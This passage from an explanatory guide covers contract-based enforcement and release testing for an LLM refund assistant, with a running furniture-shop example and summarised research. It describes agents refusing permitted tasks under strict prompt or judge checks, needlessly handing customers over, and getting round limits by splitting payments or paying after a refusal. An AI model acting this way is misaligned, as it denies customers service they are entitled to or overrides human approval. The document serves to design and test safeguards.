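The simplest adaptation puts a contract around each call to a model. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that checks whether the input has the right structure and meets the preconditions, then checks the model's output against the postconditions. If a check fails, the layer puts the error message into a new prompt and asks the model to try again, up to a set number of attempts. The messages accumulate so that the model is less likely to repeat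 a mistake.

Retries help only with violations that the check detects. Suppose the assistant's replies break R2 10% of the time and the check catches 90% of those violations. About 1% of first attempts then break the rule undetected, so they are not retried. With retries, the final violation rate is about 1.1%, however many attempts the shop allows.

The furniture shop should take care with two features of the layer. First, the layer can use a model to repair an input, for example by filling an empty field with a valid value. A delivery date filled in this way would pass a format check, but using it would break R5, which requires the assistant to hand over when it cannot read the record. Second, if every attempt fails, the system carries on and returns either the raw output or a safe default. The raw output might be acceptable if the only fault is a clumsy sentence, but for R2 and R5 the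 default should be a handover to a person.

Leoveanu-Condrei replaces Hoare's guarantee with a success probability, the share of runs that pass every check. Two models under the same contract are then interchangeable for the purposes of that contract, and the shop can compare them by success rate and cost. The paper contains no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often retries succeed.

### Contracts for a whole conversation

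Some rules allow a brief lapse if the assistant recovers, and others do not. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds this distinction into a contract with four kinds of content:

- Preconditions must be true when the session starts.
- Invariants concern the state of the session, such as whether the conversation has revealed personal data.
- Governance constraints concern actions, such as spending limits and forbidden tools.
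- Recovery mechanisms say what to do after a lapse.

Invariants and governance constraints can each be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract. A soft one, such as keeping a professional tone, allows a lapse if the agent corrects it in time.

Because a model's behaviour varies, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold, both of these are true:

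P[every hard constraint holds at every step] ≥ p

P[whenever soft compliance falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p

Soft compliance is the share of soft constraints that hold at a given step. With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, the agent may break any one of them indefinitely. If it breaks two at once, it has k steps to get back to one broken constraint.

Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses. For a shop with 1,000 conversations a week, that would permit ten a week in which the assistant breaks a hard rule. The definition helps describe reliability, but a payment limit needs a stronger mechanism than a probabilistic guarantee.

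Recovery accounts for the paper's most striking figure. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

The number of violations is the same for both percentages, but the 95% counts a session as successful if the agent repairs them all. This makes sense for tone, since the assistant can apologise for being curt, but not for a £900 payment, which it can't take back.

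Bhardwaj also models drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructions during a long session. Drift grows at a rate α, and enforcement reduces it at a rate of γ times its current size, so it settles at an average of α/γ. This result follows from the assumption that enforcement reduces drift in proportion to its size, which may not hold for real agents.

In 1,980 sessions across seven models, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The agents without contracts had no monitor to detect violations, so this comparison shows that lapses are common but not that contracts reduce them. Hard constraints held 88% to 100% of the time. Recovery always worked for the leading models but only 17% of the time for the weakest. Checking added less than 10 milliseconds per action.

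### Agents that fail together

A company may divide its work among several agents, such as one that drafts a reply and another that reviews it. People usually estimate the reliability of such a system by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the agents fail independently. The original version of Agent Behavioral Contracts made this assumption, and Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested it in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*.

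In the main experiment, pairs of agents worked on 18,000 tasks, with one agent handing its work to the other. Code scored the results. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between the two agents' failures. Choosing one from another company made no further significant difference.

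If two agents' errors overlap as much as in this experiment, using one to review the other could be almost useless. Suppose the drafting agent and the reviewing agent each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With the overlap in this experiment, both would be wrong in about 4.7%, nearly twenty times as many. The experiment tested a handoff, not a review, so the overlap at the shop might be smaller.

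Without any assumption about how agents' failures overlap, the success rate that can be guaranteed for a chain is often too low to be useful. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, their failures could all fall on different tasks and the chain might never succeed, so the guaranteed rate is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often agents succeed together and computing the lowest success rate that fits the measurements. On data from a chain of four agents, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed rate from about 25% to 41%.

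A shop that wants a second check on payments can avoid the problem by writing that check in ordinary code. There is no reason to expect code that compares an amount with £500 to fail on the same cases as the model.

### Rules about the order of events

Checking each tool call in isolation cannot enforce R3, because a single call does not show whether a £620 payment came before or after its approval. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that handles such rules by expressing them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.

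The notation adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". One of the paper's examples is a rule that a refund may come only after a policy check:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The rule is met if no refund happens before the check, or if no refund ever happens. The software turns each formula into a simple machine that reads the agent's actions one at a time and reports a violation as soon as no later action could repair it. In another example, an approval has occurred and the refund limit is $42. When the agent proposes a $50 refund, the system rejects the call before the tool runs and returns a short message explaining the problem, so the agent can try something permitted.

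Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that the policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, the test report attributes the problem to the service. Meyer used contracts to establish which part of a program was to blame for a failure, and this applies the same idea to agents.

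Temporal rules can also cover things an agent fails to do. A precondition on the refund tool doesn't catch an assistant that ignores R1 and refuses a refund, because the assistant never calls the tool. Once a refund is due, a rule such as G(refund due → F refund paid) remains pending until the refund is paid, and is broken if the conversation ends without payment. Applying the rule still requires a way to determine whether a refund is due.

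Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields. The written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
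| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The prompt and the second model achieved safety largely by refusing legitimate requests. ContrAgent was almost as safe or safer without doing so. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% for rules in the prompt but stayed at 98% for ContrAgent. However, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, and ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 68%.

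These are the best results for any of the contract methods, but the setup was favourable. SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured lists of conditions, which the researchers compiled into contracts, whereas a shop would start with rules written in ordinary sentences. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

The contracts also missed about 25% of the unsafe runs when Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs from 23 models, though they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for most of the models. The checks almost always read the events correctly, so most of the misses came from conditions that the contracts did not cover.

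Another test shows how a minor rule can dominate a compliance score. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 rules in τ²-bench and applied them to recorded runs. Claude 3.7 got the right outcome on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. When the runs also had to comply with the rules, the figure fell to 0% in every field. Nearly all its successful runs had sent a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbid. With that rule excluded, the figures were 19% to 59%. An organisation should check which rules an agent breaks before judging it by the total score.

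### Before the payment or after it

*ToolGate* (2026) checks conditions before and after each tool call. The program skips the tool if the precondition is false. Otherwise it runs the tool and accepts the result only if the postcondition holds. If the postcondition does not hold, the program marks the tool as failed and tries another.

This works well for tools that look things up, but it could be dangerous for payments. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the postcondition fails, the program tries another payment tool, and the customer gets the money twice. As Xiao and colleagues note, withholding a tool's result does not undo what the tool did. The program therefore has to check the condition that protects the shop's money before it makes the payment.

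Some facts are not available that early. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the information for different checks arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot, which can compare its plan with the house rules before it moves, but needs current information about the building to know whether a room is closed and has to monitor its speed while moving. The shop can likewise check an approval before a payment, but can confirm only afterwards that the bank accepted the payment.

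### The five-part behaviour contract

Song, whose method for rules and scenarios appears above, writes a contract as b = (C, I, A, V, G). For a refund request when the order system is down, the parts could be:

- C, the context: who the customer is, and the evidence the decision needs, here a readable order record.
- I, the input: the refund request.
- A, the acceptable outcomes: the assistant says that it cannot read the record and hands over.
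- V, the verdict: code confirms that no money moved and that a person received the case, and a model judge reads the message.
- G, the operating envelope: limits on time, cost and tool calls, plus absolute prohibitions.

The contract describes only behaviour, without naming any tool or prompt. Tests, payment code and monitoring refer to the contract by rule number. The shop can then replace its model or rename a tool without rewriting the contract.

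Song also insists on enforcing authority outside the model. The model proposes an action, and separate code decides whether to carry it out. When an action needs approval, the program saves its state and stops. Developers can test this without a language model by checking that the program stops before any money moves and responds correctly to a simulated approval and a simulated refusal.

The contract also covers what customers see on screen. If the assistant has only requested approval for a £900 refund, a green box marked "Confirmed" would mislead the customer, even if every tool behaved correctly.

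Song reports no benchmark and says the paper's case studies are not controlled experiments. The method may be sensible, but nobody has measured whether teams that use it build more reliable agents.

### What 496 model calls looked like in practice

To examine how well existing software enforces such conditions, Weng and colleagues studied 40 popular open-source agents with 13.4 million lines of code. They found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. About 48% of the outputs could determine what the program did next or were run as code. In 73% of those cases, no person saw the output before it took effect.

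Reading code reveals which checks exist but not which ones are missing. The researchers therefore split the work among four AI agents that could not see one another's material:

1. One read the code and described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it.
2. Another saw only that description and worked out which constraints the call needed. Each constraint had to prevent a specific failure without ruling out legitimate behaviour.
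3. Another saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced.
4. The last compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers checked the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all. Reviewers also checked the expected constraints without seeing the code. Their agreement was 0.95 on a measure suited to labels that are nearly all the same, and 0.60 by Cohen's kappa.

The study sorts constraints into three assurance levels. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model, and nothing checks whether the model complies. A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairing whatever fails. A capability-bound constraint is one that the model cannot break because it lacks the means, such as access to a tool.

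At 82% of the call sites, code checked something both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the call sites met their whole contract. The programs mostly checked the form of a reply, such as whether it could be read as structured data, and less often its content, such as whether it named an available action.

The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is. If a call needs four constraints and each independently has a 37% chance of being met, all four will be met only about 2% of the time. Many of the gaps were also partial. Programs checked 39% of the expected constraints in some situations but not others, and had no check for 15%. Other analysts might also have listed somewhat different constraints for each call.

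Developers rarely used the strongest level, a capability limit. Only 25% of the constraints that called for one had it, and another 40% had a code check instead. Calls that could steer the program were no better protected than other calls. Some checks also treated an empty or unreadable verdict as permission to go ahead. With such a check, the shop would pay a refund whenever the approval system crashed.

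The researchers judged only 290 of the 1,697 gaps capable of causing a security failure. In 114 of these, the missing constraint would have prevented or reduced the failure. Those 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which caused a failure when the researchers ran the software. Some failures required an attacker, but a mistake by the model was enough to cause others.

Weng and colleagues wrote a small code fix for each of the 38, enforcing the missing constraint. Every fix stopped the original failure, and 23 solved the problem completely. The other 15 left part of the problem unsolved, in some cases because the decision required a judgement about meaning. Just labelling untrusted text in the prompt gave inconsistent results. The systems tested were mostly coding assistants and general-purpose agents, so the percentages may not apply to customer service, but a shop's developers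 could easily make the same mistakes.

### A contract for R2, R3 and R5

The furniture shop can now decide how strongly to enforce each part of its rules.

| Rule | Requested in the prompt | Checked by code | Made impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (store credit from day 31 to day 60) | Explain the credit politely | Stop a message if a model judge finds a promise of cash | The assistant cannot choose between cash and credit |
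| R3 (approval above £500) | Say that a person must decide, and do not predict the answer | After each payment, compare the order's total repayments with its approvals | The assistant has no tool that can pay out more than £500 |
| R5 (unreadable order record) | Do not guess | If the lookup fails, send a fixed message and hand over | The refund tool cannot pay without reading the record itself |

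For R2, the refund tool takes an order number and the returned item. It reads the delivery date, counts the days and issues cash or credit accordingly. The assistant never supplies the date or the form of payment, so a customer who persuades it that day 31 is day 30 gains nothing. Similarly, in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a tool that settles a task takes no instructions from the agent and works only if the goal has been met. From day 61, the refund tool should pass the request to a person until the shop decides on a rule.

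The tool cannot stop the assistant from promising cash in a message. The shop needs the model judge to catch such promises, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. The code guarantees only that a message does not go out if the judge rejects it. The code should also hold the message if the judge returns no verdict.

For R3, the assistant can pay smaller refunds and send larger ones to a queue for a person, who pays them from a separate system that the assistant cannot reach. The limit has to cover the total repaid on an order, or the assistant could get round it by making two payments of £310. If the shop decides that R3 applies to store credit, the limit must cover credit too.

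The check can also fail if the customer has two chats open. The customer might request £310 in both at the same moment, and each check might find that nothing has been repaid yet. Meyer describes this problem in parallel programs, where a condition can change between the check and the action. The shop can solve it by making the payment system check the total and record the payment in one step that nothing can interrupt.

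For R5, the program detects a failed lookup and sends the handover message, so the assistant never has to decide whether to say that it cannot read the record. The lookup must report a failure explicitly rather than return a blank or a zero.

"Impossible" here means that the model can't break the rule, but a mistake in the shop's own code still can. A programmer who types 5000 instead of 500 in the refund tool has broken R3 for every customer. But conventional tests, such as the thousands of invented orders suggested earlier, are good at finding such mistakes.

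The contract also depends on a correct delivery date, so it would not catch the mislabelled dispatch date described earlier. Including the assumption "the delivery date is the day the furniture arrived" in the contract makes clear who has to fix the problem, but somebody still has to notice it.

### Where contracts fall short

Rules about meaning and tone are hard to check formally. Under R4, for example, code can miss loosely worded delivery dates. Xiao and colleagues found that most of the unsafe behaviour their contracts missed in one benchmark was of this kind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* partly solves this by having a model with a fixed prompt make the judgement, which the system records as evidence for later steps. In its travel example, the agent can book a hotel only if it has a recorded rating of at least 7, and an assessment still in progress does not count. This prevents the agent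 from skipping the judgement, though the model may still judge wrongly.

A contract can also be precise but fail to match what the shop meant. The formula given earlier for refunds and policy checks requires only that the check has happened. If the shop used it for R3 with "approval request" in place of "check", the assistant could ask for approval, be refused and pay anyway without breaking the formula. The formula would also allow any number of refunds after the first request. A correct version must require approval for the specific order and amount. The returns manager is unlikely to spot the error in the formula, but would see it immediately in a test case where a person refuses the refund and the assistant pays it. Test cases are therefore still needed even for rules that code enforces.

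After the shop has approved a tool, its inputs or effects can change while its name stays the same. For example, a payment provider might start to read amounts in pence instead of pounds. *ToolContractGate* (2026) addresses this risk by tying each version of a contract to the exact file that describes the approved tool and comparing every request with the contract. This catches a change in the description, but not a change that the provider forgot to document.

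Strict checks can block legitimate requests, as the pre-filters described earlier and the second model on SOPBench did. Code can do the same if a condition is too broad. If the shop's refund tool required every field in the order record to be complete, a missing phone number would needlessly send a customer to a person. Song counts this as a separate kind of failure, avoidable abstention, and limits it so that an assistant cannot pass its safety tests by handing every customer to a person.

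*ToolContractGate* has a shadow mode that helps find such mistakes by recording what it would have blocked while letting every request through. The shop could run a new condition this way for two weeks, with the existing £500 limit still in force, and ask the returns manager to read each case the condition would have stopped.

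## How do tests decide a release, and what do they miss once the system is in use?

The furniture shop's assistant could pass every test in March and start breaking R1 in April, even if nobody at the shop has changed it. The supplier might replace the model, or the courier might change how it records deliveries. Song argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, and that the team tends to discover them as faults in live use. The shop has to decide which changes require a re-test. It also needs a release gate, a fixed condition on test results that a new version must meet before customers use it.

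### What should trigger a re-test

Replacing the model is probably the most disruptive change. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. About 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system in the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. About 45% said they either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

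Engineers tailor prompts and tools to the model they start with, so switching to a better model can make the application worse. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) kept its old models running beside the new ones because upgrades broke its agent. Anthropic says companies with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks. This is plausible, but Marshall's figures do not compare companies with and without tests.

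The model reads the whole prompt every time, so a sentence added for R4 can change how it handles R2. The shop should re-test all five rules after any prompt edit, even one that looks small.

When a rule changes, the tests have to change before the assistant does. If the shop extends cash refunds from 30 days to 45, an assistant that follows the new rule will fail the old test for day 31. In Song's method, the team updates the contract, then the scenarios, and then the assistant.

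Changes to data are the easiest to miss, because the people who make them may not know that the assistant exists. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests that each test should list the changes that must trigger it. For R5, the shop might list any update to the order system.

Song also asks teams to keep a release manifest, a list of the exact versions of everything deployed together, including the model, prompt, tools, rules and grading instructions. If a release goes wrong, the shop can restore all the versions listed in the previous manifest. If the provider replaces the model without asking, the change counts as a new release and needs the same tests.

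### Four tiers of tests

Running every test after every edit can be slow and expensive, so Song divides the work into four tiers:

1. Tier 1 tests the ordinary code around the model, using canned replies in place of the model. It also checks that every rule has a scenario and a grader.
2. Tier 2 runs the real model on 5–15% of the test cases. These always include every safety scenario, every scenario for the contract that is changing and every failure that the team has already fixed, plus a few ordinary requests. Any breach stops the edit from joining the main code.
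3. Tier 3 runs all the cases, with many rewordings, long conversations and attacks.
4. Tier 4 compares the new version with the current one on reserved test cases before customers get it.

Tier 2 must use the same model as the live system, because a cheaper one may follow instructions differently. To limit the cost, Red Hat instead runs tests with the live model only at night, and runs unit tests on every change. That works if nobody releases a new version between the edit and the next morning.

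The furniture shop may not need all four tiers. Each run costs about three cents by the earlier estimate, so the shop could run everything after each prompt edit. Song recommends adding the full set of tiers only when problems in live use justify them. The minimum is one contract, a small set of scenarios, tests of the surrounding code, one repeatable run with the model, and live records that show which version of the contract applied.

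### A gate for each rule

Song sets a separate threshold for each scenario. The threshold is 100% of cases for rules about safety, abstention and authority, and might be 95% for ordinary quality.

Song uses invented figures to show why the overall pass rate is not enough. The example doesn't show how common the problem is. An agent decides whether to publish product reviews, and must send any review that contains personal data to a person. Its test set has 200 cases, and a case passes only if all five runs succeed. The current version sends too many angry reviews to a person, so a developer edits the prompt.

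| | Current version | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews handled correctly (of 120) | 114 | 119 | 118 |
| Unclear reviews or outdated policy handled correctly (of 40) | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Reviews sent to a person needlessly (of 20) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Reviews with personal data approved (of 20) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Overall pass rate given | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The first edit does what the developer wanted, and the overall pass rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But the agent now approves three angry reviews that contain personal data, such as a complaint about a battery that ends with the customer's email address. The gate on the personal-data rule blocks this version at Tier 2, although a gate on the overall rate would have let it through.

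The second edit tells the agent that personal data takes priority over the tone of a review. It passes Tier 2 and can go on to Tier 4. (The rows for the two edits actually add up to 95.5% and 97.5%, two points more than the totals given. This does not affect the argument.)

A gate of this kind catches a breach only if it happens during the test, and five runs will usually miss a rare one.

### Why unnecessary handovers need a limit

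The developer in that example was trying to fix a real problem. The current version needlessly sent half of the 20 relevant reviews to a person. A gate that counted only prohibited actions would have missed this, because a system can pass such a gate by sending every review to a person.

To prevent this, Song sorts every run into one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. An abstention is avoidable if the agent had the evidence and authority to act. For example, handing over a customer who wants an £80 refund is avoidable if the assistant can read the order record and is allowed to approve that amount.

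The limit on needless handovers should depend on how many cases the staff can handle. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a week and the assistant needlessly hands over 10% of them. At six minutes each, that adds ten hours of work a week. The same staff approve refunds above £500, and if their queue grows too long, they may start approving refunds without checking them, which would weaken R3.

Song treats the limit as an error budget, an idea from the engineering of large websites. The team agrees in advance how many avoidable abstentions it will tolerate, and exceeding that number blocks new releases.

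### Replaying conversations against stand-ins

The tests need an order system and a payment tool, but they should not pay real refunds, so developers can use stand-ins that return recorded data. The simplest kind plays back recorded answers in their original sequence, which causes problems when testing agents. If the recording has the customer's order first and the help page second, an assistant that looks up the help page first gets the wrong answers and fails, even though either sequence is fine.

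Song's stand-ins base each answer on the agent's request and what has already happened in the session. For example, a request for order 1042 always returns order 1042. If the agent has issued £320 of credit on that order, the next lookup shows the credit.

The recorded data must keep the blanks, conflicts and error messages of the real system, or the tests for R5 will be too easy. If the recorded delivery date for a table is 31 days ago today, it will be 32 days ago tomorrow, so the shop should either fix the clock during tests or recalculate the delivery date for each run.

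To compare two versions fairly, the developer has to keep everything else the same, including the data, graders and model settings. If someone corrects a test case, the developer has to run both versions again.

Tests that use stand-ins cannot detect changes in the real system. If the courier starts to record the dispatch date in the delivery field, the stand-in will still supply correct delivery dates and every test will pass. The shop also needs to check live data regularly, for instance by comparing a few delivery dates each week with customers' signatures. Song recommends confirming any improvement seen in simulation with a canary release, in which only a small share of customers get the new version at first.

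### Overfitting to the shop's own tests

If a developer edits the prompt until all 60 cases pass, it may still do worse on new cases, which is known as overfitting. Suppose the developer tries ten prompts, each with an independent 90% chance of passing any given case. The best of the ten will score about 96% on average, but it will still get only 90% of new cases right. A similar effect may explain why planning scores in the AssetOpsBench competition were higher on the public test than on the hidden one.

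Song's remedy is to hide some expert-labelled cases from developers and use them only to check releases. If a developer has to open one to investigate a failure, it moves to the ordinary tests and a new case replaces it. A developer who submits twenty versions is still tuning to the hidden cases, though more slowly, even if they learn only whether each version passed. So the shop should limit attempts or replace some of the cases from time to time.

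Failures in live use also become test cases. An expert removes the customer's details and writes a test that reproduces the failure. The test belongs to Tier 2 while the developer works on a fix, then joins the Tier 4 set once the fix is in. After that, the team may retire it only if the rule changes, not just because a new version fails it.

This rule partly conflicts with the one about hidden cases, because the developer has already seen any failure they have fixed. The shop should therefore report results for the two kinds of case separately. Cases from past failures show whether old faults have returned, while hidden cases better indicate how the assistant will handle new requests. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between regression tests, which should pass nearly every time, and capability tests, which start out hard and can join the regression tests once the agent passes them reliably.

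### Sorting live conversations

Once customers are using the assistant, Song has the team compare every conversation with the scenarios and the contract. A failure can then have one of three causes:

- The assistant has a defect. It promises cash on day 31, although R2 covers the situation and a scenario tests it. The developer has to fix the assistant.
- A scenario is missing. A customer writes in Polish and the assistant miscounts the days. R1 covers this, but nobody tested it. The shop needs a new scenario.
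- The rule is faulty or incomplete. Someone wants to return a chair that they received as a present, and R2 does not specify whether the buyer or the recipient gets the store credit. The returns manager has to decide.

Without this sorting, the developer may well add a sentence to the prompt in all three cases, and for the chair that would mean inventing a rule.

Software tries to match each conversation to a scenario, first by details such as the tools called and the decision reached, then by similarity of wording. If it finds a match, the grader is given the expected outcome. Otherwise the grader has only the rules, and the judge that Liu and colleagues tested did much worse with the rules alone. Grading is therefore probably least reliable for unfamiliar requests, where new kinds of failure are most likely. Song groups unfamiliar conversations by similarity and has experts review the larger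 groups.

### How often tested systems still fail

VentureBeat's 2026 surveys are the most widely quoted evidence on how often releases pass their tests and later fail. Kota summarises them as showing that roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before deployment had shipped something in the past year that passed and later failed. The results of the individual surveys are less clear-cut.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers the June survey, and VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* covers the July one. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports the August results, and Kota reports the October results.

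| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | Passed tests, then failed a customer | 50% |
| July | Not given | Passed tests, then failed a customer | Just under half |
| August | 140, of whom only those who test count | Passed tests, then failed a customer | 61% |
| October | Not given; only those who test count | Failure slipped past testing | 42% |

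The August figure of 61% is outside the range that Kota gives. In October, only about half of the failures reached customers, so the comparable figure is about 21%. Both questions covered the past year, and the two periods overlap by about ten months, so a real fall from 61% to 21% is hard to believe. Differences in wording or in who answered are more likely to explain the gap.

The respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, so *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* calls the June results "directional, not precise". Even random samples of this size would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

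The surveys also count companies rather than releases, so a company with one failure in fifty releases counts the same as a company whose only release failed. The figures don't show whether companies that test have fewer failures than those that don't. They are good evidence that passing internal tests does not guarantee success, but they don't show how well the tests work.

Trust in tests may also depend on luck. The share of companies that fully trusted automated tests was 5% in June and nearly tripled by July, mostly because of companies that had not yet had a failure get past their tests. In October, the 24% of respondents who let agents change live systems without human review reported far more of these failures than other respondents did. Human review may prevent failures, but companies that skip it may also release more often.

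Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had deployed one. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare the results.

Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of its verdicts. Experts typically reviewed the low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the rest.

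Most of these teams had already deployed an agent, and many came from the researchers' own contacts. Teams that tried to deploy without a written test suite and failed would probably not be in the sample, so the study shows that deploying this way is possible, but not that it is safe. Seven of the 20 teams were relying on expert review while they built test sets, so some may have lacked a test suite only temporarily.

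### Written tests or daily use?

Some builders think teams should spend less time on written tests and more on watching what happens in use. Raindrop makes this case in *Thoughts on Evals*, and acknowledges that it has an incentive to do so because it sells monitoring software. It argues that users ask for things nobody imagined, and that a test suite becomes a collection of problems the team already knows about. It adds that most web software can be fixed within minutes of a fault appearing, so thorough testing before release matters less than it did when programs came on discs. Raindrop would give a new model to 1% of users and watch for signs of trouble, such as complaints or repeated requests.

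This argument also comes from people who do not sell monitoring. In *evals are a scam and were being gaslit*, hacktrace argues that most AI products do not need such tests, despite running a startup funded to sell them.

Supporters of this view often cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as a successful product with no written tests. Anthropic says it did start with feedback from staff and users, but later added tests, first for narrow matters such as brevity and then for more complex behaviour. daily.dev's *Making AI work through eval hygiene* reports that these tests still missed three changes, released within six weeks, that made Claude Code worse.

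LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* replies that not everyone is building a coding agent. This matters because programmers can run an agent's code and soon see whether it works. Pan and colleagues found that most other agents provide no such quick feedback. One team got feedback on its insurance agent only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

Customer feedback could also mislead the furniture shop. A customer wrongly refused a refund under R1 will probably complain, but one who wrongly gets cash on day 45 will probably be pleased. User ratings could therefore improve when the assistant breaks R2.

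The shop also has too few customers for Raindrop's approach. If 1% of its 1,000 weekly conversations go to a new version that breaks a rule 2% of the time, the chance of at least one violation in the first week is 18%. The shop would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A company with millions of conversations would see many within an hour. A developer can correct a prompt in minutes, but the correction does not recover a £900 payment.

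In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raindrop tests its own product before release and says it could not safely change the product otherwise. It recommends about 100 test cases to catch known problems, while Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50. They disagree about how much testing to add beyond that. It makes sense for the shop to write thorough tests for rules about money, where mistakes are expensive and customers won't report them, and to learn about tone and convenience mainly from live conversations.

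### What testing costs in expert time

Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evaluation with Shreya Shankar, says they spent 60–80% of their projects' development time on evaluation and error analysis (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lenny's Newsletter, in an interview with both of them, promises methods that take 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. These figures could both be true, since the first covers building a system and the second covers maintaining it, but a company should not plan around the second alone.

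A reviewer can read about 15 conversations in thirty minutes, at two minutes each. If the assistant breaks a rule in 2% of conversations, a weekly random sample of 15 will contain a violation about once every four weeks. The session is useful only if code and a model judge have already picked out the suspicious conversations.

The setup can take much longer in regulated fields. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data. Another adapted its agent so much for each client that no shared test set was practical. Tests also need maintenance, and Red Hat recommends making each agent's author responsible for its test queries. It advises against writing them while the agent still changes every week, because they go out of date before they are much use. That advice suits tests that name particular tools, but a test that checks only whether the customer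 received store credit will still work after most changes to the assistant.

### Failures that no rule foresaw

An assistant can follow all five of the shop's rules and still cause trouble. Suppose it starts telling disappointed customers on day 31 that they would have more rights if the table were faulty. This is true, and no rule forbids saying it. Over the next month, the number of customers who report faults doubles.

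No test would catch this, because nobody thought to write one. A person or a model judge reading any one of these conversations might find it helpful and honest. The problem shows only in the totals, which supports Raindrop's argument that a judge scoring single replies cannot find patterns across many conversations. Each week, the shop could track a few numbers, such as refunds per 100 orders, the share of returns reported as faulty and the share of conversations handed over, and read a sample of conversations whenever a number changes sharply.

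Song also acknowledges this limit, since passing every tier shows only that the assistant does what the contract specifies. When monitoring turns up something new, the owner of the rules has to decide whether it is wrong. For example, the returns manager might conclude that customers should know their rights and that the shop's tables have a quality problem.

### What the law and standards ask for

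Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, so they have to set the thresholds before they see the results. A general benchmark will rarely be enough, because its makers did not design it for the system's particular purpose. Probabilistic thresholds allow for the fact that a system may not succeed every time. The article does not set a pass mark, so the provider must choose and justify one. Article 72 also requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data about how the system performs in use.

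These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A refund assistant is not on the list. But if the shop sells to customers in the EU, it must already tell them they are dealing with an AI system. Splunk's *How to Evaluate AI Systems* notes that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

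In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations test systems before deployment and regularly during use, under conditions similar to those in which the systems will operate. Organisations choose their own thresholds, as they do under Article 9. Princeton researchers go further and recommend making reliability a condition of deployment, as aviation does, with minimum levels for consistency and safety and a system for reporting incidents.

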